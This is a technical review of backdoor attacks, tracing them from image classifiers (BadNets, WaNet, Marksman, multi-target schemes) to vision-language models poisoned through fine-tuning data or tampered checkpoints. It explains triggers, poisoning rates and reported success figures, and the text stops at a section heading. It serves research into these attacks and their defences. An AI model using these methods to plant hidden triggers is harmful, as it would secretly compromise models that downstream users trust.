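# Backdoor attacks on vision-language models compared with one-to-one and N-to-N attacks on image classifiers

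## Backdoors, classifiers and captioning models

A backdoor attack uses a machine-learning model's training to make the model respond to a hidden signal, called the *trigger*. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, it produces an output chosen by the attacker, called the *target*. The trigger can be a pattern, an object or a piece of text that the attacker can place in an input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's label.

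Researchers first built backdoor attacks for image classifiers, beginning with BadNets in 2017. They then extended the attacks to language models and, more recently, to vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and usually a text prompt and generate text. An attacker who controls a VLM's output has more options than one who controls a classifier's, because a VLM can generate new sentences while a classifier can only choose a label from a fixed list.

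### The attacker's two aims

Write $I$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the backdoored classifier, $T(I)$ for the same image with the trigger added, and $y^{*}$ for the target label. The attacker wants two conditions to hold together:

$$f(I)=y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T(I))=y^{*}.$$

The second condition is the attack itself, and the first hides it, because an owner who tests the model on ordinary images will find nothing wrong. NIST notes that poisoning that degrades a model on every input usually shows up in the standard accuracy figures. By contrast, *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), points out that checking a model on held-out data does little to reveal a backdoor.

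In practice neither condition holds for every image, so papers report two rates. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images to which it gives the target label. The definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) leaves out images that belonged to the target class from the start:

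$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr\left[f(T(I))=y^{*}\mid y\neq y^{*}\right].$$

Without this restriction, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally common classes, provided the trigger did not disturb its predictions.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. The attacker usually adds the trigger to the image and replaces the label with the target. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the image, and the label stays correct. Papers calculate the poisoning rate slightly differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the original dataset, while *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) divides it by the size of the final, poisoned dataset. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples to a dataset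 of 1,000, the rates are 10% and 9.1%. The difference hardly matters at rates near 1%.

### Labels and sentences

An image classifier assigns an image $I$ a probability for each of $K$ labels and returns the most probable label. Its designers fix the list of labels before training. Training lowers the loss $-\log p(y\mid I)$, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a high probability.

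A VLM has three parts. They take a simple form in LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The *vision encoder*, in this case the pretrained CLIP encoder, turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. The *projector*, which some papers call an adaptor, converts these into vectors the same size as those that represent words in the language model. In the original LLaVA the projector is a single matrix $W$, so that $H=WZ$, where $Z$ holds the image features and $H$ the converted ones. The *language model* then takes $H$ and the text prompt and writes the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes this as a minimal template, in which image features become prefix tokens for the language model and most of the multimodal behaviour comes from the tuning data rather than the architecture. Because the image and prompt end up in one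 sequence, an attacker can put a trigger in the image, in the prompt, or partly in each.

The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Let $x$ now be the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ the answer, and let $\Psi$ stand for all the model's parameters. The probability of the whole answer is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p_\Psi(y\mid x,I)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\Psi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I),$$

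where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. This is the chain rule of probability, with no approximation in it. For the caption "a dog on a beach", the model assigns a probability to "a" given the image and the prompt, then to "dog" given the image, the prompt and "a", and so on to the end. Each factor is itself a classification, with the model's vocabulary as the list of labels. The steps chain together, however, and the number of possible captions soon exceeds any list that an attacker could write out beforehand.

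Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained VLM to examples, each made up of an image, a prompt and a reference answer. It raises the probability of the reference answers, or, what comes to the same thing, lowers the negative logarithm of that probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\ell_\Psi(I,x,y)=-\log p_\Psi(y\mid x,I)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\Psi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I).$$

Liu and colleagues compute this loss only on the answer, including where it should stop, and use the image and question as conditions. An attacker who replaces the reference answer therefore changes the part of the example that the loss scores, and puts the trigger in the image or question.

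Training a model to output a target sentence also differs from training it to output a target label. A label contributes one term to the loss, while a sentence contributes one per token, and every term after the first is conditional on the earlier words of the target as well as on the trigger. The opening words therefore have to depend on the trigger, but the model can rely on the preceding text to predict the later ones. This helps when the target is a fixed sentence, which the model can memorize, but much less when the attacker wants a different sentence each time.

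Fine-tuning can leave parts of a model unchanged. Liu and colleagues first train only the projector on 595,000 image-text pairs, then train the projector and the language model on 158,000 instruction examples, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. A backdoor introduced during this training must therefore be in the projector or the language model. Freezing the encoder gives a defender little protection, however, because *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that tests 12 attack methods on two open VLMs, reports that fine-tuning almost any major component can produce a backdoor.

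For captions the attacker's two conditions keep their shape, but the equals sign no longer fits, since two captions can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, replace it with an arrow that stands for semantic equivalence. With $F$ for the backdoored captioning model, $z$ for the target caption and $T_z(I)$ for the image carrying the trigger for $z$, their conditions read

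$$F(I)\rightarrow y \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(T_z(I))\rightarrow z.$$

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the predicted label matches the attacker's target label, which is simple to check. With a captioning model, a person or another model has to judge whether the caption expresses what the attacker intended, so the attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on the judge.

### Training on poisoned data

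Suppose the training set consists of clean examples $D_c$ and poisoned examples $D_b$. Most backdoor attacks that work through training fit one objective:

$$\min_\Psi\ \sum_{D_c}\ell_c\;+\;\lambda\sum_{D_b}\ell_b .$$

The clean loss $\ell_c$ measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones on ordinary inputs, and minimizing it serves the attacker's first aim. The backdoor loss $\ell_b$ measures how far the answers are from the target on triggered inputs, and minimizing it serves the second. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the backdoor relative to normal performance.

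An attacker who supplies only data cannot choose $\lambda$ or $\ell_b$. The victim runs an ordinary training program, which applies the same loss to every example because nothing marks the ones that came from the attacker. Hence $\ell_b=\ell_c$ and $\lambda=1$, as *BackdoorVLM* states for this case, and the two sums combine into the usual loss over the whole training set.

The value 1 belongs to sums over examples. *BackdoorVLM* itself writes the two terms as averages, and taken literally an average over a handful of poisoned examples with weight 1 would count as much as the average over all the clean ones. To see the weight that ordinary training really gives, let there be $N$ clean and $M$ poisoned examples, and write $\bar\ell_c$ and $\bar\ell_b$ for the average losses on each set. The loss over the merged set is

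$$\frac{N\bar\ell_c+M\bar\ell_b}{N+M}=\frac{N}{N+M}\left(\bar\ell_c+\frac{M}{N}\,\bar\ell_b\right).$$

The weight between the averages is therefore $M/N$, which is also the value at which the general framework of Li and colleagues reduces to BadNets. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it is about 0.01. An attacker who supplies only data can thus change the balance between the two aims only through the poisoning rate, and raising it leaves more altered examples for someone to find. The framework also has a third term, for whether a person or a program can detect the poisoned image. The attacker can still influence this term, because it depends on the trigger and not on the training program.

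### Who controls the training

Backdoor research has distinguished attackers who can change the data from attackers who can change the model for nearly as long as the field has existed. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) contrasted an insider, who can change a system's parameters or architecture, with a weaker and more realistic adversary who adds a few examples to the training set. In a *data-level attack*, the attacker only contributes training examples. In a *training-level attack*, the attacker also controls the training procedure or its loss function, and so can choose $\lambda$ and $\ell_b$. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) adds a third route, in which the attacker changes a model directly without poisoned data. This looks the same as a training-level attack to someone who downloads the resulting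 model. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still treats poisoned data as the common case and the other two routes as more complex threat models.

A data-level attack could plausibly work through a contaminated fine-tuning set. A shop that wants captions for its product photographs fine-tunes an open VLM on image-caption pairs that it partly collected from the web, and someone has planted altered pairs among them. The shop uses its own code, its own optimiser and the standard loss, and in doing so trains the backdoor into the model. The attacker in Lin and colleagues likewise supplies a small number of poisoned pairs and has no control over the victim's fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) also relies on poisoned data alone, and argues that most earlier VLM attacks require access to the model's internals or the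 ability to modify its training objective, which an outsider rarely has.

In one training-level attack, the attacker fine-tunes a public VLM with their own loss function and uploads the checkpoint, a file of the finished model weights, under an inviting description. A user downloads it, gets good captions on ordinary pictures, and starts using it. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, presents two attacks on captioning and visual question answering, TrojVLM and VLOOD, that assume this kind of control. TrojVLM adds a loss term that preserves the meaning of the caption around the attacker's text, and VLOOD adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training. Neither needs the model's original training data. In slides published by NIST, Vassilev warns that fine-tuning may be susceptible to poisoning and that open models invite backdoors.

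The shop can defend itself by searching its training set for odd pairs and controlling everything that happens afterwards. The user of the checkpoint has never seen the training data and can only examine or retrain the model, or filter its inputs. Li and colleagues observe that an attack designed for someone who can only poison the data also works for someone who runs the training, since that person can poison the data too. The reverse does not hold, so a high ASR from a training-level attack is no evidence that poisoned data alone would have achieved the same rate. *BackdoorVLM* criticizes papers on VLMs for mixing the two settings so freely that their results are often impossible to compare.

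### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A small change to an image can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Such an image is called an *adversarial example*. The attacker takes a finished model and searches for a perturbation, often too faint to see, that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. A backdoor attack requires tampering before the model is finished and a trigger in the input afterwards. In NIST's classification, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data.

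Li and colleagues drew two further contrasts between adversarial and backdoor attacks. An adversarial attacker has to compute the perturbation by optimisation, with many queries to the model, while a backdoor attacker already knows the trigger. The causes also differ, since adversarial examples exploit differences between how models and people behave, while backdoors exploit a large network's capacity to learn an extra association. The contrast in causes still holds, but the one about optimisation no longer always does. Lin and colleagues' attack plants a backdoor by poisoning and then, after training, computes a faint perturbation for whichever caption the attacker wants, using a public vision encoder in place of the victim's. No one could tell from the image alone whether it came from an adversarial or a backdoor attack.

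A comparison with a clean model separates backdoor attacks from adversarial attacks. Lin and colleagues require that a model trained without the poisoned data, shown the same triggered image, should *not* produce anything related to the target. If it does, the backdoor has contributed little. The simplest trigger in their own scheme, a small natural picture pasted into a corner, can fail this requirement because a clean VLM may notice the picture and describe it. Some attacks that are called backdoors are adversarial attacks by the definitions above. For example, *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* calls AnyDoor a test-time backdoor, but AnyDoor injects adversarial perturbations at the time of use and leaves training unchanged.

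### The link between trigger and target

In the classifier's pair of conditions, $y^{*}$ is a constant. The attacker picks it from $K$ labels and writes it into the poisoned examples, and the model learns during training to link the trigger to it. A *one-to-one attack* links one trigger to one target, while an *N-to-N attack* links several triggers, each to its own target from a finite list. Both rely on what one may call the *fixed-target assumption*, that the possible targets and their links to triggers are settled before training. This assumption barely limits the attacker of a classifier, because the classifier's list of labels is fixed anyway.

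In Lin and colleagues' conditions for captions, $z$ is a variable that ranges over captions that need not appear in the poisoned data, and the trigger must vary with it. They call this an *any-to-any* attack. It is harder to train than a stored pairing because the model has to learn a rule for getting from trigger to text. Most attacks on VLMs have been less general and have kept something fixed, whether a sentence, an inserted phrase, or the swap of one concept for another. How much of the link between trigger and target in classifier attacks remains when the output is no longer a label?

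## One trigger, one target in image classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first backdoor attack on a neural network in *BadNets*. The trigger could be as small as one bright pixel, and the target was a digit. They considered a user who pays an outside company to train an image classifier. The user chooses the architecture, holds back some test images, and accepts the network only if it does well on them. A dishonest company therefore has to find weights that let the user's architecture recognise both the objects and the trigger, because it cannot add a second network to detect the trigger.

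By the definitions above, this is a training-level attack, and Gu and colleagues did adjust some training settings in their digit experiments, but the backdoor itself came from poisoned data. *BadNets* did not closely examine how little poisoned data the attack needs. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* later repeated the attack with an ordinary training procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and found that 75 poisoned images (0.15%) were enough.

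### Digits and traffic signs

The digit experiments used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every original image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues made copies of some training images with the trigger added, gave them the attacker's label, and retrained the network with these copies included in the training set. They did this for all 90 pairs of different source and target digits.

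A network without a backdoor classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. The backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On images with the single-pixel trigger, the ASR was at least 99.91% for all 90 pairs, and it was lowest for the attack that turned a 1 into a 5.

Traffic signs are harder, because they appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. Here the network had to find each sign in an image from a car-mounted camera and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted a stop sign with the sticker to come out as a speed limit. Gu and colleagues tried three stickers:

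| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack worked more than 90% of the time with each sticker, and a user who looked only at overall accuracy would probably have accepted all three networks. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class (middle column), fell by 4 to 12 points, which a user who checked each class separately could have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although one photograph is little evidence of how often this would happen on the road.

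In a last experiment, a user downloads a backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The Swedish signs fall into five classes instead of three, so the user replaces the layers that choose the label. The attacker can then no longer aim at a particular label, but the trigger still lowers accuracy. The adapted network classifies 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the sticker, while a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, drops only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that respond to the sticker in the American network also respond to it in the Swedish one, even though the attacker's target label is gone.

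### Why training rewards the trigger

An attacker might poison 1% of a training set like CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images in ten equally large classes. They pick 500 images at random from the nine classes other than "airplane", add the trigger to each, and change its label to "airplane". Every training image that contains the trigger now has the label "airplane". Everything else in those 500 images, such as fur, wheels or antlers, is typical of some other class.

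Now suppose that the network recognises the ten classes perfectly but ignores the trigger. The nine other classes hold 45,000 images, and one in 90 of them has the label "airplane" for no reason that the network can use. When it sees a cat, the best it can do is to give "cat" a probability of 89/90 and "airplane" a probability of 1/90. With the usual negative-logarithm loss, the total over these images is

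$$500\,\ln 90\;+\;44{,}500\,\ln\tfrac{90}{89}\;\approx\;2250+497\;=\;2747 .$$

The 500 poisoned images are 1% of the training set and account for about 82% of the remaining loss. A network that uses the trigger can bring both loss terms close to zero, because it can tell the relabelled cats from the ordinary ones. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so the network learns to use the trigger.

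The calculation leaves out that a large network could also lower the loss by memorizing the 500 images one by one. That would mean learning 500 separate exceptions, whereas the trigger is one simple feature that all the images share. The experiments suggest that networks usually learn the trigger, which is easier. In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting it.

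*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tested the explanation by removing the wrong labels. If the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, the network can classify them by their ordinary content and is unlikely to learn the trigger. The attack failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The paper also reports that when the attacker put the trigger on every training image of the target class and made the images hard to recognise, the network relied on the trigger alone and so misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent.

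To measure the ASR in the worked example, take 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class. The attacker leaves out the 1,000 airplanes and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the network labels 8,730 of them "airplane", then

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{8730}{9000}=97\%.$$

A clean network that is right 94% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong labels would misclassify 540 of the 9,000 images and label about 60 of them airplanes, a rate of 0.7%. The backdoor therefore accounts for nearly all of the 97%, as long as the trigger does not cause a clean network to label images as airplanes.

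### All-to-one, all-to-all and one-to-one

The 9,000 images in this example come from nine classes, but in the *BadNets* digit attacks only one class at a time was the source. Names in this literature often blur the difference. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the target as a function $c(y)$ of the image's correct label $y$, so that the attacker's second condition becomes $f(T(I))=c(y)$. The attacks then differ in this function and in the classes that they cover:

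| Name | Classes covered | Label when the trigger is present | Example with digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target attack in *BadNets* | one source class $i$ | one fixed class $j$ | a 3 becomes an 8; no aim is set for a 7 |
| All-to-one | all | one fixed class | a 3 and a 7 both become an 8 |
| All-to-all | all | the next class, $y+1$ | a 3 becomes a 4, a 7 becomes an 8 |

Nguyen and Tran credit both all-to-one and all-to-all attacks to *BadNets*. This is right for all-to-all but a simplification for all-to-one, because the single-target attack in *BadNets* linked one class to one other class. The difference may be smaller in practice. If the training set contains triggered 3s labelled 8 but no triggered 7s labelled 7, no example trains the network to ignore the trigger on a 7.

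In an all-to-all attack, each true class still has a single target, so the attacker cannot choose the output, as Doan, Lao and Li (2022) point out in *Marksman Backdoor*. The attacker fixes one trigger and one rule for assigning targets before training. With a picture of a 3, for example, the attacker can then get only a 4.

Under all-to-one, the network can ignore the rest of the image once it has found the trigger, but under all-to-all it must also work out what the image shows. *BadNets* reports that this made almost no difference on digits, with an average error of 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones. Nguyen and Tran compared the two rules on four datasets with their own trigger and found a lower ASR under all-to-all on every one: it fell from 99.9% to 95.9% on MNIST, from 99.6% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10, from 98.8% to 98.3% on German traffic signs, and from 99.3% to 78.6% on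 CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They attribute the drop to the target changing from input to input.

The largest drop, on CelebA, may come from the network's errors on clean images. The all-to-all network classified only 78.7% of clean faces correctly, and a network that gets the original class wrong will usually miss the next class too. Such errors also explain most of the drop on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 94.4%, but not the drop on MNIST, where it was 99.4%.

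Papers on vision-language models introduced another name, "one-to-one", but use it in different senses. Lin and colleagues use it in the sense given earlier, for one trigger tied to one preset target, such as a fixed slogan or the confusion of two particular concepts. In classifier terms, the slogan is closest to all-to-one, since any image with the trigger should produce it, while the confusion of concepts looks more like the class-to-class attack in *BadNets*. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack with one trigger and one target "single-target". It uses "one-to-one" for the pairing inside an attack with several triggers, where each trigger has a different target. Its "one-to-one mappings" therefore describe what this report calls an N-to-N attack.

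### Refining the trigger

Doan and colleagues borrow the distinction between trigger and *payload* from the study of malicious software. The trigger activates an attack, and the payload is what the attack then does. They observe that researchers had studied the payload of backdoors in neural networks much less than the trigger. For example, the best-known attacks after *BadNets* each made the trigger or the poisoned images harder to notice but left the payload unchanged.

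A patch of bright pixels is easy to see. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* replaced it with a faint picture spread over the whole image. If $k$ is the picture and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1, the triggered image is the weighted average

$$T(I)=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)I .$$

With a small $\alpha$, the picture is hard to see, especially if it consists of random noise. The experiment used a face-recognition dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With 115 poisoned images and a noise pattern, the ASR was 97.4%, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 97.8%, the same as for a clean network. The high ASR depended on blending the pattern more strongly at test time than in training. At the training strength, the same network predicted the target only 54% of the time.

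The paper also used ordinary glasses as triggers, which a person can wear in front of a camera. In photographs of five volunteers wearing real sunglasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% for two of them with 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200.

Wrong labels can also give an attack away. A photograph of a frog labelled "airplane" looks odd to anyone who checks it, however faint the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* showed that finding such images can take little effort. It used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how well they fitted their labels. Inspecting the 300 with the worst fit revealed about 20 of the poisoned images.

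The paper's own attack was clean-label. A network can usually classify correctly labelled images without learning the trigger, so the attack also alters the images slightly to make them hard for a network to classify, while a person still sees the right object. The network then has to rely on the trigger. With 75 such images in CIFAR-10, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the target classes. This is weaker than the relabelling attack with the same number of images, so the attacker trades some success for better concealment. Later work reduced the data needed. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that poisons 0.05% of the training set and requires only some typical examples of the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* counts clean-label poisoning among the most troublesome threats because checks for incorrect labels cannot detect it.

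A trigger that never changes has another weakness, which is that a defender can search for one pattern that turns every image into the same class. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed the fixed pattern. A second network, the generator $g$, looks at each image and produces a trigger for that image alone. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, which requires control of the training, and the classifier's loss covers three cases. An image with its own trigger should receive the target label, an image with another image's trigger should keep its correct label, and so should a clean image. A further term,

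$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\frac{\lVert I-I'\rVert}{\lVert g(I)-g(I')\rVert},$$

becomes large when two different images $I$ and $I'$ receive nearly the same trigger. Without it, the generator would settle on one pattern for everything.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.3% and benign accuracy was 94.7%. When Nguyen and Tran gave images triggers generated for other images, the classifier still returned the correct label 88.2% of the time. This is about six points below its accuracy on clean images, so the triggers were mostly, but not perfectly, specific to their images. The attack also worked on test images the generator had never seen. Each new image gets its own trigger, but in the main experiments all the triggers lead to the same label.

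*WaNet*, the same two researchers' attack of the following year, bends the image slightly by shifting its pixels along a smooth, fixed warping field, without adding anything to it. People are worse at spotting small distortions of shape than things that don't belong in a picture, but a network can learn to detect these distortions. Because the network might learn a side effect of the warping instead of the warp itself, the training also includes images with other, random warps and their correct labels, so that only the attacker's warp activates the backdoor.

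Nguyen and Tran tested whether 40 people could spot the altered images after being taught how the attack works. Each person judged 25 original and 25 altered traffic signs for each of five kinds of trigger. Participants misjudged 28% of the *WaNet* set and at most 7.7% of the set for any other trigger. On the warped images alone, they were wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People looking for the distortion can therefore sometimes see it, and some participants noticed that a round sign was no longer entirely round.

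Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) note in *A4O* that a weaker trigger is harder to detect but succeeds less often. They therefore weaken several kinds of trigger, including blended patterns and warps, and apply them all to the same image. During training, images with only one of the components keep their correct labels, so that the network responds to the combination rather than to any single component. The combined trigger is far more elaborate than one bright pixel, but the attacker still writes the target label into the poisoned examples before training.

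## Many triggers, many targets in image classifiers

An attacker who wants a choice of targets could repeat the *BadNets* attack with a different patch for each class. Doan and colleagues tested this method, which they called PatchMT, as a baseline for their Marksman attack. They tried to make the classifier give each test image every incorrect label, for a total of 90,000 attempts on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. When they poisoned half of the training images, 99.0% of the attempts succeeded, but accuracy on clean images fell by 5.8 percentage points. When they poisoned 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, but only 48.7% of the attempts succeeded.

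The patches do badly partly because each appears in only a fraction of the poisoned images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes. A 10% poisoning rate yields 10,000 poisoned images, or 50 per target if divided evenly, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10. At this rate, PatchMT's ASR on TinyImageNet was 0.3%, about what picking one of the 200 labels at random would give.

Some attacks avoid the problem by using only a few targets. Others target every class, usually by training a second network to generate the triggers.

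### One square at several strengths

Xue, He and colleagues proposed the One-to-N attack in 2020. It uses a single pattern at several strengths, each with its own target class. Doan and colleagues likewise describe one backdoor whose intensity selects the target. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022) agree in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, explaining that the attacker changes the pixels inside a small square in the bottom right corner, and the size of the change determines the class. Chow, Wei and Yu (2024), in *Imperio*, instead describe differently coloured patches for different targets, which makes One-to-N sound like PatchMT, where each class has a separate pattern.

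The network therefore has to distinguish different strengths of the same feature, which may be why the number of targets stays small. Doan and colleagues put the limit at four. Each strength has its own preset target, so each counts as a separate trigger under the definitions used here. One-to-N, named for the single pattern its triggers share, is therefore a kind of N-to-N attack.

Hou and colleagues reimplemented One-to-N with four targets. The ASR was 99.6% on MNIST, 87.4% on CIFAR-10, 76.3% on German traffic signs and 88.2% on ImageNet-10, the ten largest classes in the ImageNet photograph collection. Chow and colleagues tried to use the same attack to target every class. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 69.2% and accuracy on clean images dropped from 92.4% to 65.7%, which any owner would notice. On the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, the ASR was 3.4%.

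These figures probably understate how well One-to-N performs. Both groups compared it with their own attacks, Hou and colleagues had no access to the original code, and Chow and colleagues may have tested different trigger colours where the original used different trigger strengths. Still, the drop in performance between four targets and 200 is too large for these factors to explain easily.

### One colour channel for each target

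Some of the same researchers then looked for triggers that a person would not see. A digital colour image stores its red, green and blue values in separate channels. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022) hide a few bytes of data in one of these channels, and the choice of channel determines the target. Data in the red channel might make the classifier output "cat", in the green channel "ship" and in the blue channel "truck". The attacker hides the data using the discrete cosine transform, a technique from image compression that rewrites each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns. Small changes to these patterns are hard to see after they are converted back into pixels.

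This is an N-to-N attack in the plainest sense, with three triggers and three targets, and it cannot go beyond three because there are only three channels. Xue and colleagues ran it five times on CIFAR-10 and on ten randomly chosen classes of TinyImageNet:

| Channel with the trigger | Average ASR, CIFAR-10 | Average ASR, ten classes of TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Green | 95.1% | 93.1% |
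| Blue | 94.0% | 91.6% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on TinyImageNet. The red channel's ASR on TinyImageNet ranged from 83.9% to 100% across runs. The abstract reports overall average ASRs of 93.95% and 91.55%, but these are the figures for the blue channel alone. The averages over all three channels are 94.0% and 92.6%. A later version, *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack*, also reports an ASR of 92.5% on ImageNet.

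A companion attack, N-to-One, requires hidden data in all three channels before the network gives a single preset label. On CIFAR-10 this worked 90.2% of the time with all three channels and about 25% of the time with only one. Using several triggers here makes the backdoor harder to set off by accident but does not give the attacker more targets.

### Several triggers for each target

Hou and colleagues use extra triggers for the opposite purpose, to keep the attack working after a defender finds and destroys one of them. In their M-to-N attack, each of N target classes has M triggers, any one of which is enough to make the classifier output that class. To explain why an attacker would want several targets, they imagine an office building with face recognition on its doors, where each manager's office opens only for that manager. An intruder who wants documents from several offices needs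 the system to recognize the same face as several different managers.

The triggers are ordinary training images. To attack the class "speed limit", the attacker picks M photographs of speed-limit signs, converts them to greyscale, and trains an embedding network to hide them in photographs of other things. Two more networks guide its training: one is trained to recover the hidden picture from the altered image, and the other to distinguish altered images from untouched ones. Without the recovery network, an embedding network trained only to keep the image looking natural could hide the picture so well that nothing remains for the classifier to learn. In a test with four targets on CIFAR-10, adding the recovery network raised the attack success rate from 11.1% to 99.4%.

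M-to-N is still a data-level attack, because the attacker trains the three extra networks privately and gives the victim only the finished images with their false labels. Hou and colleagues tried one or ten triggers per target and up to five targets, using two classifier architectures each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The ASR was never below 93.6%. Even the largest attack on CIFAR-10, with 50 triggers for five targets, succeeded more than 99.8% of the time. On ImageNet-10 they used at most two triggers per target. With five targets, the ASR was 97.2% for one trigger per target and 98.8% for two, but accuracy on clean images fell more than on the other datasets, from 99.0% to 97.0% and 96.6% respectively.

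They also found that poisoning 2% of the training set gave an attack success rate above 95%. But this experiment had only one target class, so it doesn't show how many more poisoned images each additional target requires.

An attacker who uses colour channels or One-to-N can choose the target class at inference time by applying the matching trigger, but only from the classes they set as targets when they poisoned the training data.

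### A network that makes the triggers

An attacker can remove this restriction by including every class, but PatchMT showed that using a separate patch for each of 200 classes does not work well. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), Salem, Wen and colleagues had proposed a *conditional backdoor generating network* (c-BaN), which takes the attacker's target label as input and produces a trigger for it. Triggers for different targets can appear in the same place in the image, whereas their simpler attacks needed separate places for each target.

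Doan and colleagues' Marksman attack also gives its generator the image, as Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack did, so that each combination of image and target gets its own trigger. Write $c$ for the label that the attacker wants and $g(c,I)$ for the generator's output, a pattern the size of the image. The triggered image and the attacker's two conditions are then

$$T(c,I)=I+g(c,I),\qquad f(I)=y,\qquad f(T(c,I))=c\ \text{ for every label } c .$$

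A limit on how far any pixel may change keeps the pattern faint.

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier's loss has the same form as the general objective for backdoor attacks, with a weight $\alpha$ on the backdoor term:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell\big(f(I),y\big)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{\text{poisoned},\;c\neq y}\ell\big(f(T(c,I)),c\big).$$

The generator has its own loss,

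$$\sum_{\text{poisoned},\;c\neq y}\ell\big(f(T(c,I)),c\big)\;-\;\beta\,\lVert g(c,I)\rVert_2 ,$$

where the second term rewards patterns that spread over the whole image instead of changing a few pixels. The generator looks for faint patterns that push the current classifier towards $c$, while the classifier learns to respond to the patterns that the generator currently produces. With PatchMT, by contrast, the patches stay as the attacker first drew them and the classifier has to do all the adapting. Marksman alternates between the two networks and updates the generator less often, because triggers that keep changing slow down the classifier's training.

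At a poisoning rate of 10%, Marksman's ASR was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 99.7% on German traffic signs and 99.9% on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one point. Chow and colleagues later ran Marksman and several other attacks on TinyImageNet with all 200 classes as targets:

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 55.7% | – |
| One-to-N | 14.9% | 3.4% |
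| Random patterns and locations | 46.7% | 99.9% |
| c-BaN | 46.8% | 72.0% |
| Marksman | 53.9% | 100.0% |
| Imperio | 54.4% | 99.8% |

Random patterns, another attack by Salem and colleagues, reached almost every target, so an attacker does not need a generator to control 200 classes. But they lowered accuracy by nine points, while Marksman lowered it by less than two.

### Reaching every class through data alone

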